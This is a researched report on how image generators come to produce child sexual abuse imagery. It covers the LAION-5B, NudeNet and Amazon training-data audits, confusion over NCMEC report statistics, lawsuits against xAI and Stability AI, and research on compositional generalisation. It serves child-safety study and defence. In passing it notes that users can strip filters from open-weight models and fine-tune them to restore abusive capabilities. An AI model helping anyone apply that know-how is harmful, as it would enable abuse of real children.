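# Contaminated training data and the ability of image models to generate abusive images

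## How can training data give an image model the ability to produce abusive images?

Text-to-image models such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Their developers train them on enormous collections of captioned images, mostly from the public web, and what a model can draw depends heavily on the images it was trained on. Soon after the first freely downloadable models appeared in 2021 and 2022, people began using them to make sexual images of children. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel found links to real images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned images that had been used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

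Abusive images in the training data may be only part of the reason models can produce such images. A model that has learned what children look like and, from other pictures, what adult pornography looks like may be able to combine the two. Users can also teach a model new things after its developer has released it. Which countermeasures are worth funding depends on which of these causes matters most.

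### How a text-to-image model is built

Dataset builders collect training images automatically rather than picking them one by one. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies billions of web pages. Where a page shows an image, its code gives the image's address and often a short description that the site's author wrote for search engines or blind readers. The builders extract these pairs of address and caption. LAION-5B is a list of such links and captions and contains no images, so anyone who wants to train on it must first download the images from the sites that host them. Contamination can therefore mean either abusive images in the training data or links to them. Whether a particular image reached a particular model depends on whether the link still worked on the day of the download.

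Developers screen these collections mostly for quality. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers very commonly remove small images and images with poor captions, because these make the model worse. They less often screen for what an image shows. Software does most of this screening, because paying people to look at billions of images would be extremely expensive.

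The model itself has three parts. A text encoder turns the caption or prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. An autoencoder squeezes an image into a compact numerical form and can expand it again. Between them sits the image network, which does the actual drawing. To train it, the software takes a compressed image, adds random noise, and has the network estimate that noise with the caption as a guide. In symbols, training tries to make the average of

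$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where ε is the noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, z_t is the noisy image at noise level t, and c is the encoded caption. Each error slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned.

After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, bringing the picture closer to the prompt with each step. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe what the model learns as shapes, colours and textures that it associates with labelled objects and scenes. This matters for contamination because, although a model can sometimes reproduce a training image closely, it mostly draws on associations between words and visual patterns, which it can use to produce pictures that nobody ever took.

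Developers usually train only the image network from scratch. They reuse a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder because training all three is expensive. A developer who has carefully cleaned a dataset may therefore still use components that someone else trained on an uncleaned one.

Fine-tuning means training a finished base model further on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than base training. Most of its uses are harmless. An illustrator might use it to keep a consistent style across a book, or a shop might use it to make pictures of its own furniture.

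Fine-tuning usually requires access to the weights. With closed weights, the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it prompts. The provider can check prompts and outputs, and can close accounts. With open weights, anyone can download the model and change it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that users can then disable the built-in filters, and that once a copy is on someone's computer no central authority can restrict its use. However, Creţu and colleagues observe that some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, though the provider decides what that service allows.

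### Which images count as abusive

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. United States law defines it as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows a real child.

The second definition is broad because synthetic images often involve real children. An offender may alter a photograph of a child, or generate new pictures of a child who has already been abused. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that using abuse images in training can victimise the children in them again, even if no output resembles them. British law treats a realistic AI image the same as a photograph, and covers cartoons and other non-photographic images with a separate prohibition. Laws in other countries differ, particularly on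 drawings and other fictional depictions.

Non-consensual intimate imagery, the corresponding category for adults, consists of sexual or nude images of an identifiable adult that were made or shared without consent. Web-scale datasets very likely contain some of it, but nearly all the evidence on contamination concerns CSAM, largely for practical reasons. A picture of a child being abused is illegal whatever the circumstances, but consent can't be determined from an image of an adult alone. A nude photograph that an adult published willingly can look just like one that a former partner stole.

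Child-protection organisations also keep lists of hashes, short fingerprints of files that analysts have confirmed as CSAM. A developer can compare a dataset with such a list without anyone looking at the images. For adult images, a list can grow only as people discover that their pictures are circulating and report them.

Reporting law adds to the imbalance. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), American online platforms and cloud providers must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for hash matches with known CSAM, and that Amazon said none of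 its reports concerned AI-generated material. Just over 7,000 of the year's reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM.

The most-quoted counts of AI-generated abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. IWF (2026) found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the 2025 total slightly higher, at 4,586, or about 1% of all the abuse images IWF acted on that year. These counts cover only still images, and 2025 was a low year to measure from, since IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* records 7,063 realistic items for 2024, nearly all of them stills. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in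 2025, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that some makers may have switched to video as open video models spread. The counts include only what analysts found and could identify, so they depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. One child may also appear in many of the images. Analysts have labelled an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata pointed that way, so the true number could well be higher. The totals also don't show which model made an image or what was in that model's training data.

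### Three places the ability could come from

The simplest explanation is that the training data contain abusive images. Creţu and colleagues assume that a well-trained model can generate the concepts in its training data, including CSAM if the data contain it. If most of the ability came from there, prevention would be comparatively easy. Developers would match every dataset against the hash lists, use classifiers to look for unknown material, delete what they found, and train on the rest. The model would lose nothing that legitimate users want. Models already in circulation would remain a problem, because deleting an image from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

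Removing abusive images from the training data is right for the sake of the children in them, however much safer it makes the model. The model may still be able to produce such images through compositional generalisation, the second possible source of this ability. Compositional generalisation means combining concepts learned from separate examples into an image unlike any in the training data. It is a large part of what makes image models useful. For example, a model asked for a lighthouse made of knitted wool will probably produce one, even if its training data contains no such image.

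Creţu and colleagues apply this to the American legal definition of CSAM, which they split into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A dataset can contain millions of images of each concept without any that show both. Hash matching removes some of the images that show both, but even if it removed all of them, the model could still combine the two concepts from the images that remain. Removing every image of children, or every image of sexual conduct, would remove the CSAM and also one of the two concepts.

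If combination is the main source, prevention requires a much larger sacrifice, because the developer has to give up a legitimate ability, either drawing children or drawing sexual content. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, recommend removing images of children from any dataset that also includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. This approach, called concept filtering, removes every training image that shows a chosen concept. It is much harder than deleting known illegal files, because the software has to find every child in billions of pictures, including those in the background.

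Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model after its release, either on abusive images or on ordinary photographs of one child to reproduce that child's likeness. IWF analysts have found models plainly based on known victims of abuse. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, traces some of the origins of generated CSAM to the open-source community, whose advances had made adult content increasingly realistic before people used the same models and techniques for CSAM. This history is hard to assign to a single cause, because adult material taught the models to depict sexual content and fine-tuning may have supplied the rest.

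If fine-tuning is the main source of this ability, the original developer's choice of data matters less and the decision to release the weights matters much more. Prevention then also depends on the sites that host altered models and on criminal law. Pandey reports that Britain has made it illegal to adapt a model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model, and that developing one designed to produce hyper-realistic material carries up to five years in prison.

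Researchers disagree somewhat about how well careful data curation, which means choosing and screening data before training, can protect a model against fine-tuning. Ó Ciardha and colleagues hold that it can make a model harder to tamper with, but grant that determined fine-tuning can undo the protection. The experiments they cite for this, by O'Brien and colleagues, used language models, and the result may not carry over to image models. Creţu and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their tests on image models, fine-tuning could bring a concept back even when the filtering had been perfect.

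They also propose a standard for success that depends on the kind of release. With closed weights, a user should need so many attempts to produce an abusive image that trying is hopeless. With open weights, altering the model to produce such images should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. The second standard is very demanding, because fine-tuning is attractive for how little effort it takes.

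All three sources can also contribute to one model's ability. A base model may have been trained on a contaminated dataset that also contained many ordinary pictures of children and much adult pornography, and a user may then have fine-tuned it. An image from that model does not show which source made it possible, so police seizures and hotline counts cannot determine how much each source contributes.

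### Why nobody has run the obvious experiment

A direct test would be to train two models from scratch on the same data, except that only one dataset includes abusive images, and compare what they can produce. But the researcher would have to possess CSAM to train one of the models and try to generate more of it to test both, and either step is a crime for almost everyone.

Researchers instead use a harmless proxy concept with a similar structure. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses, where the glasses represent the sexual content. They removed images of children from the training data as well as automatic methods allowed, trained new models on the remaining data, and had human raters judge whether the models' pictures showed a child with glasses.

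An experiment of this kind provides evidence about combination and, with an extra round of training, about fine-tuning. Testing contamination requires a different comparison, between a model trained on some images that show the two harmless concepts together and a model trained only on images that show them separately. Even then, the results for glasses might not apply to abusive images. Glasses are a small, rigid object that looks much the same on a face of any age, and adding them to an image of a child could be easier or harder for a model than adding sexual content.

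## How much abusive material has been found in training data?

Researchers can count the abusive images in an existing dataset if someone else views them, but they can't lawfully train a model on such images to see what it learns. David Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM among the about 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. A Canadian charity found nearly 680 abusive images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. Amazon confirmed 4,376 abusive images in data it had gathered for its own models.

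These numbers are small relative to the size of web-scale datasets, but they are probably all underestimates, because the searches relied mostly on lists of images that child-protection organisations already knew about. They also cover only data that somebody was able and willing to search.

### How an audit works

American law makes it a crime to search for or view CSAM, even for research. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), the police and hotlines such as NCMEC may hold the images, AI developers generally may not but can get the hashes, and members of the public can get neither. An outside auditor therefore needs partners. For his audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined several search methods with help from Microsoft, Thorn, NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), the charity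 that runs Canada's tipline.

LAION-5B was too big to check in full. In Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel said that the scanning service he used accepted about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking 5.85 billion links would take about 37 years. He therefore started with the entries most likely to be abusive, based on their captions and LAION's automated prediction of whether each image was sexual. This makes an audit feasible, but the sample may miss abusive images that the software misclassified as harmless.

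The next step is perceptual hash matching, which looks for altered as well as exact copies of known images. Thiel used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching system for CSAM. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), PhotoDNA turns a picture grey, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into parts and records measurements as a list of numbers. Resizing a photograph barely changes these numbers. If h(x) is the list for image x, and K is the set of known abusive images, the software flags x when

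$$\min_{k \in K} d\big(h(x), h(k)\big) \le \tau$$

where d measures how far apart two lists are and τ is the threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. A higher threshold catches more altered copies and also flags more innocent pictures. Services that scan large numbers of files normally set it strictly, as *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes. As Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains, the method compares how images look and takes no account of what they depict, so pictures of two quite different things can match.

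Thiel's team sent Microsoft the links to the candidate images rather than downloading them, and Microsoft's service fetched and checked the images. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so the service could not scan those images. Hash matching also can't recognise an abusive image that nobody has reported. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another web-scraped dataset, notes that a dataset with no matches contains no catalogued CSAM but may still contain unknown CSAM or non-consensual images of adults.

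A cryptographic hash is stricter and matches only identical files, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. NCMEC gave Thiel access to its database of these hashes, which he could compare with the hashes that LAION's records already included for many images. This let him identify an image even if its link had died.

People still have to check the matches because the software sometimes makes mistakes. C3P's analysts are legally allowed to do this, and they sorted what Thiel sent them into abuse, false alarms and pictures of people whose age they couldn't determine. Thiel wanted this done first because he planned to use the confirmed images as starting points for further searches. He told Hendrix that a false match, such as a picture of a toaster, would have spoiled the next step.

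That step was a nearest-neighbour search. LAION-5B came with an embedding for each image, a list of numbers that represents what the image shows. Images with similar subjects have similar embeddings, so the auditor can look for the entries closest to a confirmed one, even when the two pictures look quite different. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for one segment of the dataset, where PhotoDNA had found 27 matches. Searching for their neighbours produced 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these. The search more than quadrupled the number of matches, although the 88 were copies of only 43 different images. The method's weakness is that it mainly finds material similar to what the auditor has already found.

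Finally, Thiel ran a classifier from Thorn on images that PhotoDNA had not flagged. A classifier estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM from the picture alone, so it can find images that are not on any list. Its results are much less certain than hash matches because it has to judge a person's age from appearance. Thiel passed the highest-scoring images to C3P, whose analysts made the final decision.

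### The LAION-5B audit

People had suspected the problem for some time. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes messages from 2021 in which a lead engineer at LAION wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". Google's developers audited LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, after using it to train the first research version of their Imagen model. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and decided it was unfit for public use. In August 2022 somebody told Hugging Face, the site that hosted LAION-5B, about an entry whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. A LAION engineer removed it seven months later.

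None of this gave a count, and early searches found nothing. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM without finding any. The first sample Thiel tested, after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, also produced no matches. Thiel found abusive images only after changing how he chose candidates to test, which is a good reason to distrust any quick check that finds nothing.

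Thiel published his results on 20 December 2023 and concluded that anyone who had downloaded the images in LAION-5B, even late in 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. The 3,226 suspected instances are about one in every 1.8 million entries. An instance that C3P did not validate may still be genuine, because C3P's analysts could not view images that had gone offline. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that C3P confirmed matches "where possible".

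Other sources give different totals. *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (David, 2023), published in The Verge, reported at least 1,679 illegal images. The 404 Media article that gave the two main totals also gave a figure of at least 2,000. LAION (2024) produced two more totals when it compared the dataset with lists of known material before releasing a cleaned version.

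| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected instances in Thiel's report, from all his methods together |
| 1,008 | Instances that outside experts validated; LAION describes them as links still live in December 2023 |
| At least 1,679 | Illegal images, according to David |
| At least 2,000 | Suspected entries that 404 Media describes as confirmed with third parties |
| 1,714 | LAION-5B entries that matched a list of 3,114 hashes Thiel sent to LAION in 2024 |
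| 2,236 | Entries that matched any list LAION received from Thiel, C3P or the IWF |

The figures of 1,679 and 2,000 are hard to reconcile with the others. They may count matches from only some of Thiel's methods, or they may come from different versions of his report, since Stanford's record lists several modifications in the week after publication. The safest figures to quote are 3,226 and 1,008, provided that the first is described as "suspected" and the second as "validated".

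Thiel called his result a significant undercount and gave four reasons, which 404 Media quotes. The industry's hash lists are incomplete, many of the images had gone offline, he had no access to the images LAION had originally collected, and the classifiers that label images as unsafe have limited accuracy. If 30% of abusive links had died, like the links he checked overall, dead links alone would make the true number about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what he found. But he expected abusive images to disappear faster than others, because hosts take them down. He guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times as many as he found. That would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000 images if he meant the suspected total, and even 16,000 would be about one entry in 360,000.

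LAION disagrees with the larger estimates. It matched the dataset against more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, as well as Thiel's, and argues that the resulting 2,236 links are an upper bound that refutes claims of "many thousands". Because the lists were so large, the total is good evidence that exact copies of catalogued images number in the low thousands, but it is not an upper bound on all abusive images in the dataset. LAION matched only exact hashes of images and links, so it could have missed resized copies and could not find images that were not on the lists. LAION also argues that the real number is lower because many of the links are dead. Dead links reduce the number of images someone can download today, but a developer who trained a model in 2022 may have downloaded those images while they were still online.

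LAION had tried to filter the data before releasing it. Its software compared each image with unwanted keywords, but LAION chose some of them poorly. Thiel gives the example of "underaged", a legal category that an image model is unlikely to recognise. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known abusive image while building the dataset.

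The audit does not establish which models were trained on these images. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel says the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images labelled as sexual. Google said Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it does not use LAION's data.

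Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune pointed out that other public datasets may contain such images too. *Who's in and who's out?* examined CommonPool, another very large collection of captioned web images, and found that 1.03% of its samples came from websites labelled as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable for work. This figure describes the images' sources and does not measure how many show abuse. By 2024 some dataset builders had begun to check their own data for CSAM. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes how PixelProse, a collection of images with detailed captions, was scanned with PhotoDNA before release.

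### NudeNet

In October 2025 C3P published an audit of NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult websites. Researchers used the dataset to train classifiers that recognise nudity, not image generators.

*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), reports nearly 680 images that C3P knows or suspects to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. C3P found them through image matching and manual review. More than 120 show victims whom C3P or others had already identified. A site that distributes academic datasets had offered the dataset since June 2019, and it stopped offering the images C3P found after C3P sent a removal notice.

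This is about one image in 1,000, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since C3P used a broader category and its analysts could look at the pictures. But the difference is so large that the source of the images probably explains much of it. A collection made from sexual images will include some of people under 18, because neither the sites nor the people who copy from them reliably check ages. As with LAION-5B, the count leaves out unknown material, since C3P searched only for images it had seen before.

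The dataset had spread widely among academics. C3P found more than 250 works that had cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who used the images may have had illegal material on university computers without knowing it. Those who relied on the classifier did not need the images, but their software had learned to recognise nudity partly from pictures of abused children. Researchers use nudity classifiers to clean other datasets and to test generators, so abuse images had helped train tools meant to prevent harm.

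### What Amazon found in its own data

An AI company can search its training data for abusive material before using it, without making the data public. Amazon did this on a large scale in 2025, comparing material mostly from the public web with hashes of known CSAM. In July 2025, the press published NCMEC totals that included Amazon's reports, but Amazon did not explain how few of those reports were correct until April 2026.

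In a letter to Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM, removed them all before training, and reported them to NCMEC. People at Amazon then reviewed the instances and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

The share of flags that turn out to be correct is known as precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true matches}}{\text{true matches} + \text{false matches}} = \frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047} \approx 0.4\%$$

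About 249 out of every 250 flags were wrong. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce such a result when its target is very rare. Suppose a company scans ten billion images, 5,000 of them known CSAM, and its software catches every one but also wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. It will raise about a million false alarms, and only 0.5% of its flags will be correct. If the company set a stricter threshold, the software might miss 1,000 of the abusive images but wrongly flag only one harmless image in 100 million. It would then raise about 100 false alarms, and 98% of its flags would be correct.

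These numbers are invented because Amazon did not tell Grassley how many images it had scanned. Without that total, nobody can turn the 4,376 into a contamination rate and compare it with LAION-5B's. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that the company deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

This threshold is sensible for cleaning data, because a company with billions of images loses almost nothing by deleting a million harmless ones to catch more abusive ones. It is a bad threshold for reporting to a hotline, where somebody has to deal with each report. Amazon could have deleted everything its software flagged and had people check the flags before reporting them, but it sent them all. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, said that the reports held almost no information about where the images came from, so her staff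 could do nothing with them. Amazon says it has since added filters that greatly reduce false alarms, and that it has given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it has them.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had also turned up possible CSAM, which they reported. Meta said it scans its training data but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report. NCMEC said companies other than Amazon had sent very few reports, but much more detailed ones than Amazon's. The number of reports also depends on how much a company scans and how strictly it sets the threshold, so fewer reports do not necessarily mean cleaner data.

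### How the flags became "AI-generated" images

For about six months, much of the public mistakenly believed that the images Amazon had flagged were made by AI. The confusion arose because NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A company may be reporting an abusive image that a user generated, a written request for one, a known abuse photograph that a user uploaded, or a match in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, these reports look the same.

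In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, doubted from the start that these were AI-generated images, but neither the newspaper nor NCMEC explained the figure. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that none of Amazon's flags concerned AI-generated images, which means that at least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports were about something else. Amazon's letter in April showed that nearly everything it flagged in 2025 was not CSAM of any kind.

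NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its form over several years, but that its statistics would still depend on what companies chose to tell it. NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. She blamed Amazon for flooding the tipline and NCMEC for publishing a total without questioning what it meant.

Kale and colleagues repeated the error in July 2026, after it had been corrected, when they wrote that NCMEC had received more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025. They compared this with 7,000 reports in 2023 and 2024, but NCMEC's totals were 4,700 for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. Their argument about the obstacles to safety research doesn't depend on these numbers, but readers will probably keep repeating them.

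Misuse may well have grown quickly in 2024, but the tipline's totals can't show by how much. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), published before Bloomberg's report, treats the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 reports as a sign that people were increasingly misusing image generators. However, Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. Those reports, nearly half of that year's total, may also have come from scans of training data.

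### Training data that outsiders can't check

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because its makers had published it. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but the companies behind most commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders have to rely on what each company chooses to disclose.

Testing the finished model is not yet a good substitute for inspecting its training data. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews membership inference, a set of methods for inferring from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular image. Current methods don't consistently keep false positives as low as a court would need. They work better on small add-ons fine-tuned on a few images than on large base models. The investigator must also know which image to test for, so these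 methods can't count the unknown abuse images in a private dataset.

A lawsuit filed in California in August 2026 may force Elon Musk's company xAI to disclose more. The plaintiff, who sues as Jane Doe 1, is a survivor of child abuse, and images of her abuse have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*, she alleges that xAI trained its Grok model on real images and videos of child abuse, and she seeks to represent thousands of other victims. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a further allegation that xAI also trains Grok on the model's own abusive outputs.

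No court has ruled on these claims. Grok's terms of service treat anything posted on X as training material, and the complaint infers that Grok has probably learned from the abuse images people post there. This is plausible, but outsiders don't know what xAI removed before training. The complaint also alleges that known hash values of the plaintiff's images have been found in deepfakes made with Grok. Even if true, this would not prove that xAI trained on the images, because a hash match means that an output is nearly the same as an existing file, which can happen when a user uploads the file and asks Grok to alter it. The Irish Examiner article *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* quotes a passage of the complaint that accuses Grok of generating abuse images "using real images" of the victims, which could describe either training or editing.

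xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the lawsuit. Musk had written in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, but that was a statement about Grok's outputs, months before the complaint, and does not address its training data.

Three teenagers in Tennessee had already brought a separate case against xAI. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that the case now includes more plaintiffs and names Stability AI as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the case, says the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of training its open-weight models on CSAM and releasing them without adequate safeguards. Those plaintiffs can cite Thiel's audit of the dataset from which Stability AI took its training images. There is no public dataset to audit for Grok, so the plaintiffs will probably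 need xAI's own records to prove what Grok was trained on.

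## Can a model generate something it was never shown?

Image models can often produce combinations that were missing from their training data, as researchers have repeatedly shown with harmless subjects, but the models are unreliable at it. In one experiment, a model put unfamiliar colours on familiar shapes without a mistake. In another, a model trained without images of smiling men could hardly ever generate one.

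Whether a model trained without abusive images could still make them depends largely on whether it can combine children and sexual content as easily as a colour and a shape. The evidence comes from harmless combinations and from theories about why some of them work.

### How a model can combine two concepts

Suppose a dataset contains red teapots, blue teapots and red umbrellas, but no blue umbrellas. A model could fit these pictures by storing three unrelated patterns, but then a request for a blue umbrella would match none of them. It could also represent colour and object separately, and then it would already have both parts of a blue umbrella.

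In the simplest kind of separate representation, the numbers that stand for a picture are the sum of one set for its colour and one set for its object. If r is the representation, then

$$r(\text{blue umbrella}) = r(\text{red umbrella}) + r(\text{blue teapot}) - r(\text{red teapot})$$

The two teapots differ only in colour, so subtracting one from the other leaves the change from red to blue, which the model can apply to the umbrella. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proved that a model with exactly this structure needs to see each colour and each object in only two combinations to handle all the others. The paper studied models that recognise images, not models that generate them. The large pretrained models it tested did better than chance on unseen combinations but still made mistakes, which suggests that real models only partly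 have this structure.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model can do this, because a model can fit its training images without learning to separate the elements in them. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) describes several models trained on the same pictures of one to three simple objects, with the objects' positions given as input. Bradley then tested them with more than three positions. A model that received the positions as marks on a grid could sometimes place seven objects correctly, while a model that received them as a list never managed more than three. Since the training pictures were the same, the difference came from how the positions were supplied.

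Bradley's explanation is that instructions combine well when each controls its own part of the picture. For two instructions c₁ and c₂, this means that the probability of an image x splits into separate factors:

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = p(x_{M_1} \mid c_1)\; p(x_{M_2} \mid c_2)\; p(x_{\text{rest}})$$

Here M₁ and M₂ are sets of pixels that don't overlap. A model that works this way can follow both instructions even if it wasn't trained on them together, because neither affects the other's pixels. When Bradley rebuilt the list-based model so that each part of the picture depended only on nearby positions, the new version worked with up to nine objects.

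In many requests, the instructions affect the same pixels. Asking for a watercolour of a cat, for example, changes every pixel, including the cat's. Bradley shows that the same reasoning can still hold if the two instructions control separate features inside the network, such as style and content. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley found little separation in the pixels but some evidence of it in the internal features.

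### Why the ability can appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) watched a model acquire this ability during training. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained the model on four of these: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. They then tested it on the other four. They used coded labels instead of sentences to rule out failures caused by misinterpreted captions.

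By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it made almost everything red until about the tenth pass because red was more common in the data. Around the twentieth pass, it began to draw blue objects that differed from a training image in one property. The small blue triangle differed from every training image in at least two properties, and the model could not draw it until around the fortieth pass, well after it had learned to reproduce its training data.

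Okawa and colleagues scored each picture with three classifiers, which estimated the probability that its shape, size and colour were right, and multiplied the results:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{shape}) \times P(\text{size}) \times P(\text{colour})$$

The multiplication makes the weakest skill decisive. The invented numbers below show a model that learns colour last.

| Stage of training | Shape | Size | Colour | Average | Product |
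|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The average rises by about half, while the product rises more than tenfold. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from how Okawa and colleagues score the model, and they show that an additive score for the same model climbs much more smoothly. But the product is the more useful measure, because someone who asks for a small blue triangle wants all three properties. Because the product can rise so sharply, a developer who finds that a half-trained model can't combine two concepts has learned little about whether the finished model can.

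They also offer a simple formula for how long this takes. If a model has a fixed chance p of learning each skill at every step, never forgets one, and learns them independently, the chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

If p is 10%, the model needs 22 steps for a 90% chance of having one particular skill, 32 steps for all three of a set of three, and 44 for all ten of a set of ten. A combination of more skills takes longer to learn, but the model can still learn it if training continues and the data teach every skill. Real skills are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

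The model also needed a minimum number of examples. About ten images of a large blue circle were enough for it to start changing colours, but changing shapes took more, and below a certain number it couldn't change them at all. Okawa and colleagues concluded that a developer who wants to keep a harmful concept out of a model might only have to remove enough examples to stay below the threshold, rather than every one. But they tested this on a dataset of 5,000 simple shapes, and they warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

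The researchers repeated part of the work on photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, using gender, hair colour and smiling as the three properties. The model again tended to learn nearby combinations before distant ones. They attributed the one exception to the dataset having more women than men. By the end of training, the model had not reached full accuracy on every combination.

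### The experiment with blond hair and glasses

The glasses experiment by Kale and colleagues is closer to the real problem because it tests whether a model can combine two kinds of images of people that appeared only separately in its training data. They trained models on 4,000 CelebA images of blond people without glasses, plus a varying number of images of people with glasses who were not blond, so no training image showed a blond person wearing glasses.

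The models produced such people anyway, though rarely. With 750 images of glasses, about 0.1% of the pictures showed the combination, and with 1,000 images about 1.5% did. Kale and colleagues take this fifteenfold increase from a third more data as support for the kind of threshold that Okawa and colleagues had found. The exact size of the jump is uncertain, because the lower figure is so small that a few errors by the software that checked the pictures could change it noticeably.

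These percentages measure how often the model produced the combination when the researchers did little to encourage it. In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blond, they tried to get the model to produce it. The combination then appeared in about 9% of pictures after training on only 64 images of glasses, and in 27% after training on 250. The change of hair colour may account for some of the difference, but Kale and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how they generated the pictures. They describe the first experiment as measuring propensity and the second as measuring capability.

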